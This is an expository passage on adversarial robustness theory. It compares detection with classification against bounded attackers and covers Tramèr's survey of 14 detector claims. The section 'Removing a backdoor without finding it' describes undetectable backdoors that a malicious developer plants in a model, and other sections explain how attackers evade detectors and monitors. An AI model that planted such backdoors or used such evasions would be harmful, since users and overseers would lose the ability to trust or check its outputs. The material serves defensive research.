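Some systems have to output a label even when an input looks suspicious. For this case, Garg and colleagues use the signature's validity as the label. An input consists of an encoded random string $[x]$, $n$ copies of one signature and the encoded key. The signature is valid for $x$ if the label is 1 and is a random invalid string if the label is 0. The classifier outputs 1 if at least one copy is valid.

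An attacker must damage all $n$ copies to turn a 1 into a 0, which takes at least $n$ flips, and must forge a signature to turn a 0 into a 1. The classifier therefore has negligible risk against computationally bounded attackers with $\rho n$ flips (Theorem 14). A computationally unbounded attacker can write a valid signature over one of the copies with at most $\ell(n)$ flips, which turns every 0 into a 1 and raises the risk to one half.

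The classifier can avoid this weakness by outputting 1 when most of the copies are valid, which lets it withstand $\rho n$ flips even from unbounded attackers. Such an attacker can alter at most $\rho n$ copies, and $\rho$ is below one quarter for any code of this kind, so most of the copies stay unchanged. Theorem 14 thus shows that a classifier for this task can be robust against bounded attackers but not unbounded ones, although the task also allows classifiers that are robust against both.

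### A gap between attackers implies hard problems

Could a classifier be safer against bounded attackers than against unbounded ones without any cryptography? Theorem 18 shows that it would at least have to rely on hard problems in NP. Suppose that an efficient learner produces classifiers with risk at most $\alpha$ against bounded attackers and at least $\beta$ against unbounded ones, that $\beta - \alpha$ is not negligibly small, and that an efficient program can generate the data. Garg and colleagues turn such a learner into a generator of hard logical formulas:

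1. Train a classifier and draw a fresh clean input $x$ with its label $y$.
2. Write a formula whose solutions are the inputs $x'$ within the permitted distance that the classifier accepts and mislabels. This is possible because an efficient program can check any proposed $x'$.

The formula has a solution with probability at least $\beta$, but an efficient solver finds one with probability at most $\alpha$, since any solver is also an attacker. If $\alpha$ is 10% and $\beta$ is 50%, we can join many such formulas into a single formula that requires solutions to 30% of them. The joined formula almost always has a solution, but an efficient solver will often fail to find one. Requiring solutions to many joined formulas at once makes the solver's chance of success negligible.

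This conclusion is stronger than P ≠ NP, because the formulas are hard on average. It is weaker than the existence of one-way functions, which would require a way to generate hard formulas together with their solutions. Garg and colleagues leave open whether a gap between attackers also implies one-way functions.

The formula in step 2 contains the classifier's program, so the bound $\alpha$ has to hold even for attackers who can read that program. The theorem doesn't cover a classifier that is safe only because its program is secret. Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019) propose a defence of this kind in *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*. They train many two-way classifiers, each on a secret random division of the classes into two groups. Each class has a codeword that records its group in every division. The system outputs the class whose codeword is close to the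 classifiers' answers and abstains if no codeword is close. Two codewords typically differ in half their positions, so an attacker must change many answers without knowing the divisions. The proof covers only attackers who choose all their queries in advance, and it rests on an assumption about trained classifiers that Shi and colleagues support with experiments on CIFAR-10.

### Where Tramèr's reduction fails

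The simplest signed task shows how bounding attackers affects Theorem 4. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Overparameterization from Computational Constraints* as a random label $b$, a signature of $b$ and an encoded verification key. With the sizes used above, the detector that checks the signature is robust to 10,000 flips by bounded attackers.

Suppose an attacker writes zeros over the label and the signature, which takes at most 501 flips and no computing power. Only the encoded key is left, and it is independent of the label, so no classifier can do better than guessing, however much time it has. Tramèr's theorem therefore cannot apply to bounded attackers, because it would then guarantee a classifier robust at 5,000 flips.

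Tramèr's proof fails for bounded attackers at the search step. The classifier of Theorem 4 searches for any accepted input within 5,000 flips. That input could contain the label 0 with a valid signature of 0 or the label 1 with a valid signature of 1, and an exhaustive search can find either. If it returns the wrong one, the detector mislabels a point within 10,000 flips of the clean input, as the proof says. But finding that point amounts to forging a signature, which no bounded attacker could have done, so the point doesn't count against the detector.

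Against unbounded attackers, a robust detector guarantees that clean inputs with different labels are far apart, and this distance makes correction possible. Against bounded attackers, a detector only needs nearby inputs with the wrong label to be hard to find. Grossman, Holmgren and Yogev define a similar property for codes in *Transparent Error Correcting in a Computationally Bounded World*. A code has high pseudodistance if no efficient algorithm can find two messages with nearby codewords, even though such messages may exist. Their example is a scrambled one-to-one mapping from $n$-bit strings to $n$-bit strings. Every string is a codeword, so nobody can correct even one flipped bit, but the pseudodistance can still be about $n/2$.

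### Repairing an input instead of rejecting it

In the simplest signed task, the label is gone, so even a classifier with unlimited computing time would fail. Showing that limited computing time is the obstacle requires a task where a slow classifier could still recover the label, as in Corollary 9. There, the signed string is $(y,z)$, where $y$ is the label coordinate and $z$ determines the label but hides it from efficient programs.

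Corollary 9 alone doesn't separate detection from classification against bounded attackers, because its hardness result concerns unbounded ones. The attack that makes the old task hard doesn't separate them either, because it changes only the label coordinate. A classifier that isn't allowed to reject can undo this change by trying both values of the coordinate and outputting the one for which the signature is valid. The same method works for any fixed number of flips in unknown positions.

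This search is safe because it is efficient. If it ever found a valid signature on a wrong string, the attacker and the search together would be an efficient forger, which the security of the scheme rules out. The exhaustive search in Theorem 4 is not efficient, so this argument does not apply to it.

But the repair works only if the signature survives, and the construction behind Corollary 9 does not protect it. An attacker can overwrite the label coordinate and the signature with zeros, again using at most $\ell(n)+1$ flips. This leaves the classifier with only $z$ and an unrelated key. If it could still predict the label noticeably better than chance, anyone could predict $y$ from $z$ by attaching a freshly generated key and running the classifier, which would contradict the hardness of the old task.

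The signed task therefore separates detection from classification against bounded attackers, although Garg and colleagues don't draw this conclusion. In the numerical example, an efficient detector is robust at 10,000 flips, but 501 flips reduce every efficient classifier to guessing. A slow classifier can ignore the label coordinate and the signature and recover the label from $z$, so efficient classifiers fail only because they lack computing time.

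The result needs only one-way functions secure against programs with built-in information. The pseudorandom generator with a label coordinate can serve as the old task. The signature doesn't have to be especially short, as long as overwriting it takes fewer than half the flips that the detector tolerates. A longer encoding of the key can ensure this. The linear code needs the less-studied assumption about LPN with preprocessing, but its detector also withstands unbounded attackers, who can defeat the signature detector with $\ell(n)+1$ flips. Only the linear code gives a computational separation in the original sense.

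### When the signature survives

The separation disappears if the task protects the label and signature well enough. Garg and colleagues (2022) do this with a list-decodable code. A list-decoding algorithm finds every message whose codeword lies within a given distance of the input. The classifier decodes the key, lists the possible pairs of label and signature, and outputs the label of a pair that passes verification. The original pair is always on the list, and a bounded attacker can't add a valid pair with the other label.

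This classifier never rejects and needs no training examples. If the original pair makes up a fraction $R$ of the length of its codeword, the classifier withstands changes to a fraction $1-\sqrt R$ of the codeword's symbols. With $R = 1/16$, it withstands changes to 75% of the symbols, while ordinary decoding can correct only about 47%. An unbounded attacker can defeat the classifier by changing half of the symbols to produce a word halfway between a signed 0 and a signed 1.

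Micali, Peikert and colleagues had already applied this method to sending messages, in *Optimal Error Correction Against Computationally Bounded Noise*. They prove that combining signatures with any code that has an efficient list-decoding algorithm lets a receiver recover the one correct message from as many errors as the algorithm can handle, provided that the source of the errors is computationally bounded. For binary codes, this raises the tolerable share of errors from one quarter to just under one half. The sender signs many messages with the same key, so an attacker could try to pass off an old message as the current one. The sender therefore numbers the messages, and the receiver picks the most recent valid one.

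To repair inputs at distance $\epsilon/2$, a classifier needs a signature that survives $\epsilon/2$ changes and an efficient way to produce a list of candidates that includes the original. If a task violates either condition, the classifier may be unable to classify these inputs correctly. The signed label-coordinate tasks violate the first condition.

A signed version of the random linear code could violate the second. Suppose a well-protected signature accompanies each codeword, and an attacker flips a random 10% of the codeword's bits. An efficient classifier could recognise the right codeword by its signature but would have no known way to find it. However, the signature must not reveal the codeword. Unforgeability doesn't guarantee this, because a scheme can be unforgeable even if every signature contains a copy of the message.

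The parity checks already detect tampering in that task, so the separation doesn't need a signature. A signature would also let the detector catch larger changes. In the 8,000-bit example, an attacker who can flip about 4,000 bits can turn a clean input into one from the other class that passes every parity check, but a computationally bounded attacker couldn't sign the result.

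## Models in which attacker and defender both have limited computing power

The signature tasks limit the attacker's computing power but keep Tramèr's rule that the attacker may change only a limited part of a clean input. Gluch and colleagues drop that rule and let the attacker submit anything it can compute, with both sides having limited computing power. Their paper has two very different versions. Gluch and Goldwasser wrote the first in April 2025, and Struss joined them for the revision of October 2026.

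The April version contains an efficient proof that, for classification, a defender can detect attacks if and only if it can "mitigate" them, that is, answer them correctly. This is compatible with the linear-code task, which rules out a similar-looking efficient reduction, because a mitigating defender may still refuse to answer.

### A game in three rounds

The April game goes as follows:

1. The defender trains a classifier $f$ on random examples and publishes it, but may keep some private notes.
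2. The attacker studies $f$, draws examples of its own, and sends a batch of inputs.
3. The defender responds to the batch.

In a defence by detection, the defender responds with a single bit that either flags the whole batch as an attack or accepts it. In a defence by mitigation, the defender also sends a new list of labels, which needn't agree with $f$.

Both kinds of defence must meet three conditions, with an error rate $\varepsilon$ and a small failure probability $\delta$. First, the published classifier must mislabel at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of clean inputs. Second, the defender must rarely flag a clean batch. Third, any efficient attacker must have at most about probability $\delta$ of producing an unflagged batch in which more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels are wrong. The labels in this third condition are those given by $f$ for detection and the fresh labels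 for mitigation.

### Detection from mitigation, without a search

One direction of the equivalence is trivial. Given a detector, the mitigating defender runs it, copies its flag, and outputs $f$'s labels.

For the other direction, the detector runs the mitigating defender and compares its fresh labels with those of $f$. The detector flags the batch if the defender flags it, or if the labels differ on more than a $4\varepsilon$ fraction of the inputs.

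Suppose that $\varepsilon$ is 1% and a batch has 1,000 inputs. On a clean batch, $f$ and the mitigating defender each make at most 20 errors with high probability (1% of the batch, plus 10 to allow for chance). They therefore disagree on at most 40 inputs, and the detector does not flag the batch. Suppose instead that an attacker finds a batch on which $f$ makes more than 70 errors. If the detector does not flag it, $f$ and the mitigating defender disagree on at most 40 inputs, so the mitigating defender must have made more than 30 of the same errors without flagging the batch. The mitigating defender's guarantee makes this very unlikely.

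The comparison runs each program once and weakens the guarantees only by constant factors. The detector tolerates an error rate of $7\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon$, and its false-alarm rate can rise to about $8\delta$.

### Why a separation survives

Tramèr's Theorem 4 turns a detector into a classifier that has to label every input. The corresponding step here produces a defender that flags exactly the batches the detector flagged. This requires no search, because the defender doesn't have to find the right label for a tampered input.

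The parity-check detector for the linear code labels every possible clean input correctly and flags everything else, so it is a defence by detection even against arbitrary inputs. The equivalence turns it into a defence by mitigation with the same labels and flags. But a defender that never flagged inputs would have to label codewords with 10% of their bits flipped, which no efficient learner can do if learning parity with noise is hard.

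A robust classifier corresponds to a mitigating defender that never flags. A defender of this stricter kind still gives a detector, but the converse need not hold, so only one direction of the equivalence remains. That direction cannot replace Theorem 5, which doubles the distance at which a defence works, because the comparison catches only attacks that the mitigating defender already handles.

### Arbitrary inputs instead of small changes

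The game does not involve distance, so the factor of two disappears. Tramèr takes the correct label from the clean original, but an arbitrary input may have no original, so Gluch and colleagues assume a ground truth that assigns a label to every possible input.

In the game, the attacker can also send unaltered clean inputs that $f$ mislabels, an option absent from Tramèr's model. If $f$ is wrong on 1% of clean inputs, an attacker with 100,000 labelled examples can collect about 1,000 of these and send them as a batch. The defender must then flag the batch or correct its labels, whereas Tramèr's risk counts such inputs only in proportion to how often they occur.

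Goldwasser, Kalai, Kalai and Montasser had studied arbitrary test inputs in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020), where a learner may abstain on individual inputs. The April version calls that model equivalent to defence by detection. The October revision, which changes the definition of a defence, instead lists three differences:

- In the 2020 model, the learner sees the unlabelled test inputs before it commits to anything. In the revision, the defender publishes its classifier and its rule for flagging before the attacker moves.
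- The 2020 guarantee combines few errors on the inputs that the learner labels with few abstentions on clean inputs. The revised definition puts no limit on how often a defender flags clean inputs.
- The 2020 guarantee holds against unbounded attackers but covers only classes of bounded VC dimension. The revision limits everyone's computing power and doesn't limit the VC dimension.

The missing limit on false alarms weakens the revised definition considerably, as the numbers below show.

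### Tasks with many valid answers

Comparing two lists of labels relies on each input having one correct label. Two flawless translations of the same page may differ in every sentence, so a disagreement between translations does not show whether either is wrong.

The April version builds a task where this makes detection impossible although mitigation is possible. Each question has a level $k$, and clean questions have level $k$ with probability $2^{-k}$. A question at level $k$ contains a signature and a short proof that whoever wrote the question knew $k$ different signatures of a fixed message. A correct answer contains the same kind of proof for at least $k + \lfloor\sqrt{k}\rfloor$ signatures. The proofs don't reveal the signatures. The only way to obtain signatures is to draw examples, so a defender who draws more examples can answer harder questions.

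Half of the clean questions are encrypted with fully homomorphic encryption, which lets anyone run a program on encrypted data and get an encrypted result without learning what the data are. The published model can therefore answer an encrypted question while the question's level stays hidden.

Suppose that training collected 100 signatures, and that the published model contains a proof for every level up to 100. Because an answer has the same form as a question, the attacker can feed the model its own answers:

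$$1 \to 2 \to 3 \to 4 \to 6 \to 8 \to 10 \to 13 \to \dots \to 88 \to 97.$$

After 21 correct answers, the attacker holds a question at level 97. Answering it takes a proof for 106 signatures, which the model doesn't have. A clean question is this hard with probability $2^{-97}$, so failing on such questions hardly affects the model's accuracy on clean inputs.

The attacker encrypts this question and sends it. Half of the time it sends an ordinary unencrypted input instead, so that the share of encrypted questions looks normal. The detector can't see the level, so it must treat the attack like any other encrypted question. Extra examples don't help the detector. With enough signatures, it could compute a correct encrypted answer, but it still couldn't tell whether the model's own encrypted answer was good enough.

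A mitigating defender never flags a question, so it doesn't need to know whether the question is adversarial. It keeps the 100 training signatures private, collects 20 more after the question arrives, and answers with a proof for 120. An attacker with too few signatures of its own can only reuse the model's proofs, so it can't pose a question above level 100, and no question up to that level requires a proof for more than 110.

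A model could defeat the attack by answering unencrypted questions badly and encrypted ones well, because the attacker would then stop climbing too early and send a question the model can answer. To prevent this, the task uses a scheme in which every identity has its own decryption key, and each encrypted example comes with the key of one random identity. The attacker encrypts its test questions for an identity whose key it holds, so it can read the model's replies, but the detector almost certainly lacks that key.

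This doesn't mean that answering correctly is easier than detecting in the sense used for classification. The user of the mitigating defender always gets a correct answer, but nobody can recognise the questions on which the published model would have failed. Publishing the stronger defender would not help, because the attacker could then work up to that defender's limit.

### From three possibilities to two

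The comparison trick is older than the April paper. In an earlier paper, *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) prove that every learnable classification task has at least one of a defence by detection, a watermark, and a transferable attack.

A watermark here lets a model's owner prove ownership. The owner trains the model together with secret queries that look like clean inputs. Anyone who takes the model and has much less computing power than the owner will answer these queries badly, while someone who trains a model from scratch with the owner's resources can answer them well.

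A transferable attack is a single procedure for generating inputs that look clean but fool every defender with a given amount of computing power. The attacker doesn't need to see the defender's model.

The proof uses a game between one player who plants a watermark and another who tries to remove it. If the remover does well enough, it can be used to build a defence. The defender publishes an ordinary model, has the remover answer each batch too, and flags the batch if their answers differ too often. If the remover does badly, either a watermark or a transferable attack exists.

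Głuch and colleagues give an example of a transferable attack that uses points on a circle, with one half labelled 0 and the other half labelled 1. Half of the clean inputs are encrypted, along with their labels. With $\varepsilon = 1\%$, an attacker that has seen about 100 examples can locate the boundary to within about 1%. Half the time, it sends an encryption of a random point in this narrow region, and otherwise it sends an unencrypted point. A defender with the square of the attacker's budget might reduce its overall error to 0.1%, but its remaining errors all lie near the boundary, so it still mislabels about 10% of points there. Only half of the points sent are from this region, so the attack causes an error rate of about 5%. The attacker succeeds with less computing power than the defender and without knowing the correct labels of the points it sends.

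Strictly, this isn't a classification task, because one label has many valid encryptions. The theorem about the three possibilities covers only tasks with a unique label.

### An attack or a defence for every task

The October revision shows that the watermark isn't needed if one side has enough of an advantage. It measures computing power by circuit size, which is roughly the number of elementary operations. Take any two-label task that circuits of size slightly below $\sqrt{S}$ can learn. Ignoring logarithmic factors, at least one of these exists:

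- a transferable attack of size $S$ that defeats every defender of size $\sqrt{S}$,
- a defence of size $S$ that withstands every attacker of size $\sqrt{S}$.

For example, if a trillion operations aren't enough for a defence against attackers with a million, then some attack with a trillion operations defeats every defender with a million. (More precisely, one of the two exists at every sufficiently large input length, and which one may depend on the length.)

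The proof again uses a game, in which the attacker picks a small circuit that produces an input and the defender picks a small circuit that labels the input and decides whether to flag it. The defender's score is a weighted sum of the probability that its circuit labels the input correctly and the difference between how often the circuit flags attacks and how often it flags clean inputs. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that the game has a value, which each player can secure by choosing circuits at random with the right probabilities.

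Suppose the weights give a defender a score of 1 if it labels 90% of attacks correctly, or if its flag rate shifts by one percentage point. If the game's value is below 1, the attacker's random strategy keeps every small defender below both thresholds, so it is a transferable attack. If the value is at least 1, the defender's random strategy does well against every small attacker and can be turned into a defence.

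An optimal strategy could mix exponentially many circuits, too many to build. But Lipton and Young proved in 1994 that choosing uniformly among a small number of circuits is nearly as good. About $\sqrt{S}$ circuits are enough here. Each has size about $\sqrt{S}$, so their total size is about $S$, which explains the quadratic gap.

The defender still has to publish a classifier before the attacker moves, so it publishes an ordinary learned model and keeps the random strategy private. It tosses a coin in advance to choose between two ways of flagging an input. On heads, it uses the strategy's own flag. On tails, it flags the input if the strategy's label differs from the published model's, as in the April comparison.

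### How much the defence guarantees

For a published model with an error rate of 1%, the attack raises the error rate to at least 10% and shifts the flag rate by less than one percentage point. The defence guarantees only that every small attacker either causes an error rate below 25% or shifts the flag rate by at least 0.005 percentage points. If the rule flags about half of the clean inputs, detecting such a small shift takes hundreds of millions of inputs.

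The shift can also go in either direction, so the rule may flag attacks less often than clean inputs. A robust detector must decide about each input and accept almost every clean one. This defence does neither, so the theorem does not show that every task without a transferable attack has a robust detector.

These constants are nevertheless a large improvement on those from the earlier theorem. Gluch and colleagues show that that theorem also implies that every task has an attack or a defence, by converting watermarks into transferable attacks. But for an attack that causes 10% errors, this result allows the flag rates to differ by 80 percentage points, which any defender would notice.

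Some tasks do have a strong defence. Suppose inputs are whole numbers, labelled 1 at or above an unknown threshold and 0 below it. If the largest training example with label 0 is 412 and the smallest with label 1 is 421, the examples determine the label of every number outside 413 to 420. The defender flags the numbers in this range and labels all others. The labels it gives are always correct, even against an attacker with unlimited computing power, and with enough training examples it flags almost no clean inputs. Głuch and colleagues prove more generally that tasks of bounded VC dimension have defences against such attackers.

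### A transferable attack from public-key encryption

For a true classification task with a transferable attack, the revision uses public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt. A clean input consists of the public key, the label $y$ and an encryption of $y$. For any other input with this key, the correct label is whatever bit the ciphertext contains. The attacker sends

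$$(\text{public key},\ y',\ \text{encryption of } y),$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are independent random bits. An efficient defender can't read the ciphertext, so it is wrong half the time and can't notice that $y'$ is unrelated to it.

This is another label-coordinate task, and the earlier ones yield transferable attacks under a weaker assumption. In the pseudorandom generator task, for example, the attacker can replace the label coordinate with a random bit, and the rest of the input still hides the label from efficient defenders. This argument requires only one-way functions and doesn't appear in the revision.

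The assumption can't be weakened much. Głuch and colleagues prove that every transferable attack yields a pair of distributions that differ substantially but that programs within the defender's computing limits cannot tell apart. Efficiently generated pairs of this kind exist exactly when pseudorandom generators do. The argument still has a gap, because generating the pair may require examples from the task, which an efficient program may not be able to produce.

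The revision also shows how to add a transferable attack to any task. The construction attaches an encryption of 0 to every clean input and defines the true label as the original label plus the encrypted bit, so clean inputs keep their labels. An attacker replaces the attached ciphertext with an encryption of a random bit, which changes the true label half the time in a way the defender cannot detect.

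This change would be harmless under Tramèr's definition, where the correct label is that of the clean original, so a classifier can ignore the ciphertext. A task can thus be indefensible in one model and no harder than before in the other, so results about transferable attacks don't carry over to robust classifiers at a given distance without further argument.

### Computing after the input arrives

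For the generative task, the revision compares a defender that answers with its published model to one that computes a new answer after seeing the input, which Gluch and colleagues call an active defence. The earlier version compared detection with mitigation.

With $K$ training examples and on the order of $\sqrt{K}$ more for each input, an active defence succeeds against attackers with up to $K/4$ examples. No published model trained on $K$ examples succeeds, even against an attacker with only about $\sqrt{K}$ examples, up to logarithmic factors. The attacker makes the published model fail at least about a quarter of the time and barely changes how often inputs are flagged. In the April version, the attacker needed only a constant number of examples. The revised attack uses fresh identities for every test, so the encrypted question it finally sends is just like those on which the model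 failed.

A second version of the task replaces signatures with running time. It uses a long computation that nobody can speed up much by doing several steps at once. A question at level $\ell$ contains the state of the computation after $\ell$ steps and a proof that the state is correct. The answer must contain a state at least $\sqrt{\ell}$ steps further on. An active defender continues from the state in the question, so it needs only about $\sqrt{\ell}$ steps, even if reaching that state took very long. It can also do this under encryption. After training of size $S$, an active defence slightly larger than $\sqrt{S}$ is enough against attackers of size proportional to $S$.

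The result on running time holds only if the published model takes far fewer than $\sqrt{S}$ operations to answer a question. Otherwise the defender could publish the active procedure itself. The result on examples needs no such limit, but both results rely on several advanced cryptographic tools, including a special form of identity-based homomorphic encryption. These tools require much stronger assumptions than the linear code does. Gluch and colleagues take the results as formal support for experiments in which reasoning models became more robust with more computation per query.

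The running-time task also shows that a generative task can have neither a transferable attack nor a defence when the gap between the two sides is just below quadratic. The active procedure needs only the question, so it is itself a small defender that no attack of size proportional to $S$ can defeat. This rules out a transferable attack, and no published model is a defence. Classification with a gap below quadratic and generation with a quadratic gap or more remain open.

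The revision no longer includes the April equivalence as a separate result, but the argument still works for classification under the new definitions. A defender with an active defence can keep its published model and, half the time, flag an input if the active answer differs from the published label. The other half of the time, it uses the original flag. If an attack fools the published model but not the active answer, the two labels differ much more often than on clean inputs, and the flag rate shifts. The new defence needs about as much computing power as training and answering combined. The defender can draw in advance any examples the active defence would have drawn later, and keep them private. So computing a new answer after the input arrives can help a classifier, but the defender could also use the same computation to flag the attack.

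### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Mitigation without detection is also possible when the attacker trained the model. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a malicious developer builds into a model, such as a fraud detector approving tax returns that have been altered in a secret way. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a developer can plant backdoors that no efficient test can find. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, show how to remove some of these backdoors without detecting them. They compare this to handwashing, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

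The method comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program $P$ adds and subtracts modulo 1,000 but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $700 + 600$, pick a random number, say 250, and use $P$ for three easier-to-trust sums:

$$700 + 250 = 950, \qquad 600 - 250 = 350, \qquad 950 + 350 = 300 \pmod{1000}.$$

The random number cancels out, so the result is right if all three answers are, which happens about 61% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely. The procedure never runs $P$ on the original sum, so it works even if $P$ gets that sum wrong.

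Goldwasser and colleagues apply the same idea to models for tasks whose true labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a Boolean function of a type that includes shallow decision trees. They need only query access to the model, and they guarantee that the corrected output is essentially the same as that of a clean model generated independently of the suspect one. Their assumptions concern only the true labels and the data, not the developer's honesty.

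Randomised smoothing, a common defence against adversarial examples, also queries a model several times, but at points close to the input. A malicious developer can corrupt the whole neighbourhood of a chosen input without noticeably reducing the model's overall accuracy. The self-correcting method instead queries points that are each distributed like clean data, and a model that is accurate on clean data can't be wrong on many of them.

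Undetectable backdoors are consistent with the April equivalence, under which mitigation implies detection. "Undetectable" means that nobody can tell by examining the model whether it contains a backdoor. The defender can still look for attacks that use the backdoor by comparing the model's answers with the corrected ones. A single disagreement could be an ordinary error, but an unusually large number in a batch is suspicious.

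Self-correction could in principle replace the search in Theorem 4 on tasks with suitable structure, but linearity alone isn't enough. In the linear-code task, adding a random codeword to a tampered input produces a different codeword with the same bits flipped, so the new input is exactly as hard to classify as the original.

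## What measured detectors and classifiers show

Theorem 4 gives a way to check published claims about real detectors, because a claim of robustness at $\epsilon$ implies an equally robust, though slow, classifier at $\epsilon/2$. Researchers know roughly what accuracy to expect at $\epsilon/2$ from years of testing robust classifiers on the standard image collections. Tramèr compared those results with the claims made for 14 detectors in papers dated 2017 to 2021. For 12 of the detectors, the claims imply a classifier more robust than the best one available in 2022.

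### Fourteen detectors

The survey covers MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). Some of the papers state a robust error directly. Others give a false-positive rate (FPR), which is the share of clean images that the detector rejects, and a false-negative rate (FNR), the share of attacked images that it accepts. In those cases Tramèr uses the bound

$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}(f_{\text{det}}) \le \text{FPR} + \text{FNR} + R(f_{\text{det}}),$$

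where the last term is the ordinary error rate on clean images. A defence fails on an image if it mislabels the clean version, rejects the clean version or accepts an attacked version with a wrong label. Adding the three rates may count some images twice, so the actual claim can only be stronger than the bound suggests. For example, Raghuram and colleagues' CIFAR-10 detector had 5% ordinary errors, rejected at most 20% of clean images and accepted at most 19% of attacked ones. Its robust risk is then at most 44%, which amounts to a claimed robust accuracy of at least 56%.

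Miller and colleagues' 2019 CIFAR-10 detector is claimed to have a robust accuracy of at least 75% against attackers who can move an image by up to 2.9 in Euclidean distance. If so, Theorem 4 implies that some classifier has a robust accuracy of at least 75% at a distance of 1.45. The best classifier Tramèr knew of got only 30% at that distance under a standard attack, and a stronger attack could only lower this figure. Tramèr used a ready-made classifier, and one trained for attacks of exactly this size might do better, but the 45-point gap is large.

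Seven of the 16 comparisons in the survey (two detectors appear twice) are:

| Images | Attacker's limit $\epsilon$ | Detector's claimed robust accuracy at $\epsilon$ | Best classifier's robust accuracy at $\epsilon/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4.2, Euclidean | at least 99% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.9, Euclidean | at least 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel value | at least 66% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | 26/255 per pixel value | at least 80% | 44% |
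| ImageNet | 2/255 per pixel value | at least 30% | 55% |
| ImageNet | 10/255 per pixel value | at least 76% | 30% |
| ImageNet | 26/255 per pixel value | at least 7% | 5% |

The claims for two detectors, those with 66% and 30%, are below the best classifier. Tramèr describes the implied robustness of the other 12 as far beyond the state of the art. That is fair for most of them, but three exceed the best classifier by only two to seven points.

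### Why fixed attacks inflate the claims

A robust detector has to withstand every permitted change to an input, but most of the 14 papers report tests against a few fixed attacks, which are designed to fool the classifier without accounting for the detector. The changes these attacks make often have side effects inside the network that a simple statistical test can detect. An attacker who knows the test can look for changes that fool the classifier and also pass the test, so a detector that catches nearly all of the fixed attacks may catch almost none of the attacks designed to evade it.

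A few of the papers consider informed attackers, but Tramèr suspects that the attacks were too weak. Raghuram and colleagues claim that their MNIST detector has a robust accuracy of at least 74% at a Euclidean distance of 8.9, which is much larger than the average distance from an MNIST image to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker who can change an image that much can replace a 3 with a clean image of an 8. A detector has to accept clean images, so no detector can prevent this, however much computing time it has.

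Tramèr notes that stronger attacks later broke several of the surveyed detectors. The detectors' figures are therefore poor evidence that detection is easier than classification.

### Certified defences

Certified defences don't have this problem, because their robust accuracy comes with a proof that covers every permitted change. Tramèr compares a certified classifier from 2020 with a certified detector that Sheikholeslami and colleagues published in 2021, both on CIFAR-10. The classifier has a certified robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, so by Theorem 5 there is a slow detector with 39% at 8/255. The published detector is fast and has 37% at 8/255. When both distances are doubled, the classifier has 33% at 8/255 and the published detector has 32% at 16/255.

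Tramèr takes this as support for the view that, with current techniques, detectors can handle perturbations about twice as large as classifiers can. The agreement is striking, but it rests on only two pairs of numbers. It also shows that a fast detector can achieve most of the factor of two that Theorem 5 allows.

The certified results are weaker evidence about computation, because certified accuracy depends on how well the defender can prove robustness. A digital image has finitely many versions within 4/255, so a defender with unlimited time could check them all. That would certify every image on which an ordinary classifier is in fact robust, without changing any of the classifier's labels.

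If a fast certified detector reached 60% at 8/255, Theorem 4 would imply a slow classifier with 60% at 4/255. This would be unsurprising, because an ordinary classifier from 2021 already withstands strong attacks at 4/255 on about 79% of images. If those attacks are close to the best possible, exhaustive checking would certify most of those images. A gap between certified detectors and certified classifiers could therefore come entirely from the computation needed to prove robustness, rather than the computation needed to label images correctly.

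### Data or computation?

The claim of 75% at 2.9 could still be correct if the classifier at 1.45 exists but is too slow to run, as in the linear-code task. Tramèr leaves this possibility open but doubts it, because the robustness of image classifiers seems to be limited by data rather than computation.

Part of the evidence is Schmidt and colleagues' proof about extra training examples, which holds regardless of computing power. Tramèr also cites three studies from 2019, including one in which Carmon and colleagues improved robustness with unlabelled images. The main practical evidence comes from adversarial training, which attacks the training images and teaches the network to label the attacked versions correctly. On CIFAR-10, this can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images but far lower accuracy on new images, so a lack of computation does not seem to limit the training procedure.

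The last point is weaker than it looks, because a fast program could also reach 100% robust accuracy on the training data in the linear-code task. It could store every training example and give each input the label of the nearest stored one, but it would do no better than chance on new codewords with 10% of their bits flipped. Yet a slow classifier could solve the task from the same examples. Perfect accuracy on the training data can therefore occur both when data is scarce and when the task is computationally hard.

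*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), includes a test of whether extra data helps. They trained the same network for the same number of passes on different mixtures of original CIFAR-10 images and 50 million images from a generative model. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was 56.9% with only original images, 73.6% with only generated ones and 73.8% with the best mixture.

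The generative model was trained on CIFAR-10, so its 50 million images contain no new information about the world. Generating them used computation to get more out of the original 50,000 training images. The 17-point gain therefore suggests that computation, and not only data, was part of the limit. In a separate comparison, a larger network and five times as many passes raised robust accuracy from 71.3% to 75.0%.

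Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robustness grows with network size and with the number and quality of generated training images. Their networks had between 6 million and 316 million parameters. The best one trained on 300 million generated images, took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations to train and reached about 74% robust accuracy at 8/255. Their fitted curves level off near 90%. They estimate that people would also get about 90%, because roughly a tenth of the attacked images no longer match their original labels.

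According to the same curves, reaching the human level would take about $10^{30}$ operations even with unlimited data, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of 2024. This extrapolates a billionfold from the largest experiment, so the exact number means little. But if it is roughly right, more data alone won't bring current training methods to the human level.

Results on ImageNet support the same conclusion. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 classifier with about a billion parameters, trained on about five billion examples. Its robust accuracy is 71% against perturbations of size 4/255, more than ten percentage points above earlier work.

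Tramèr's premise needs correcting because both data and training computation limit the robustness of current image classifiers. This correction doesn't support the claim of 75%, since the extra computation in Theorem 4 happens at inference, and none of these experiments varied the amount of computation used then.

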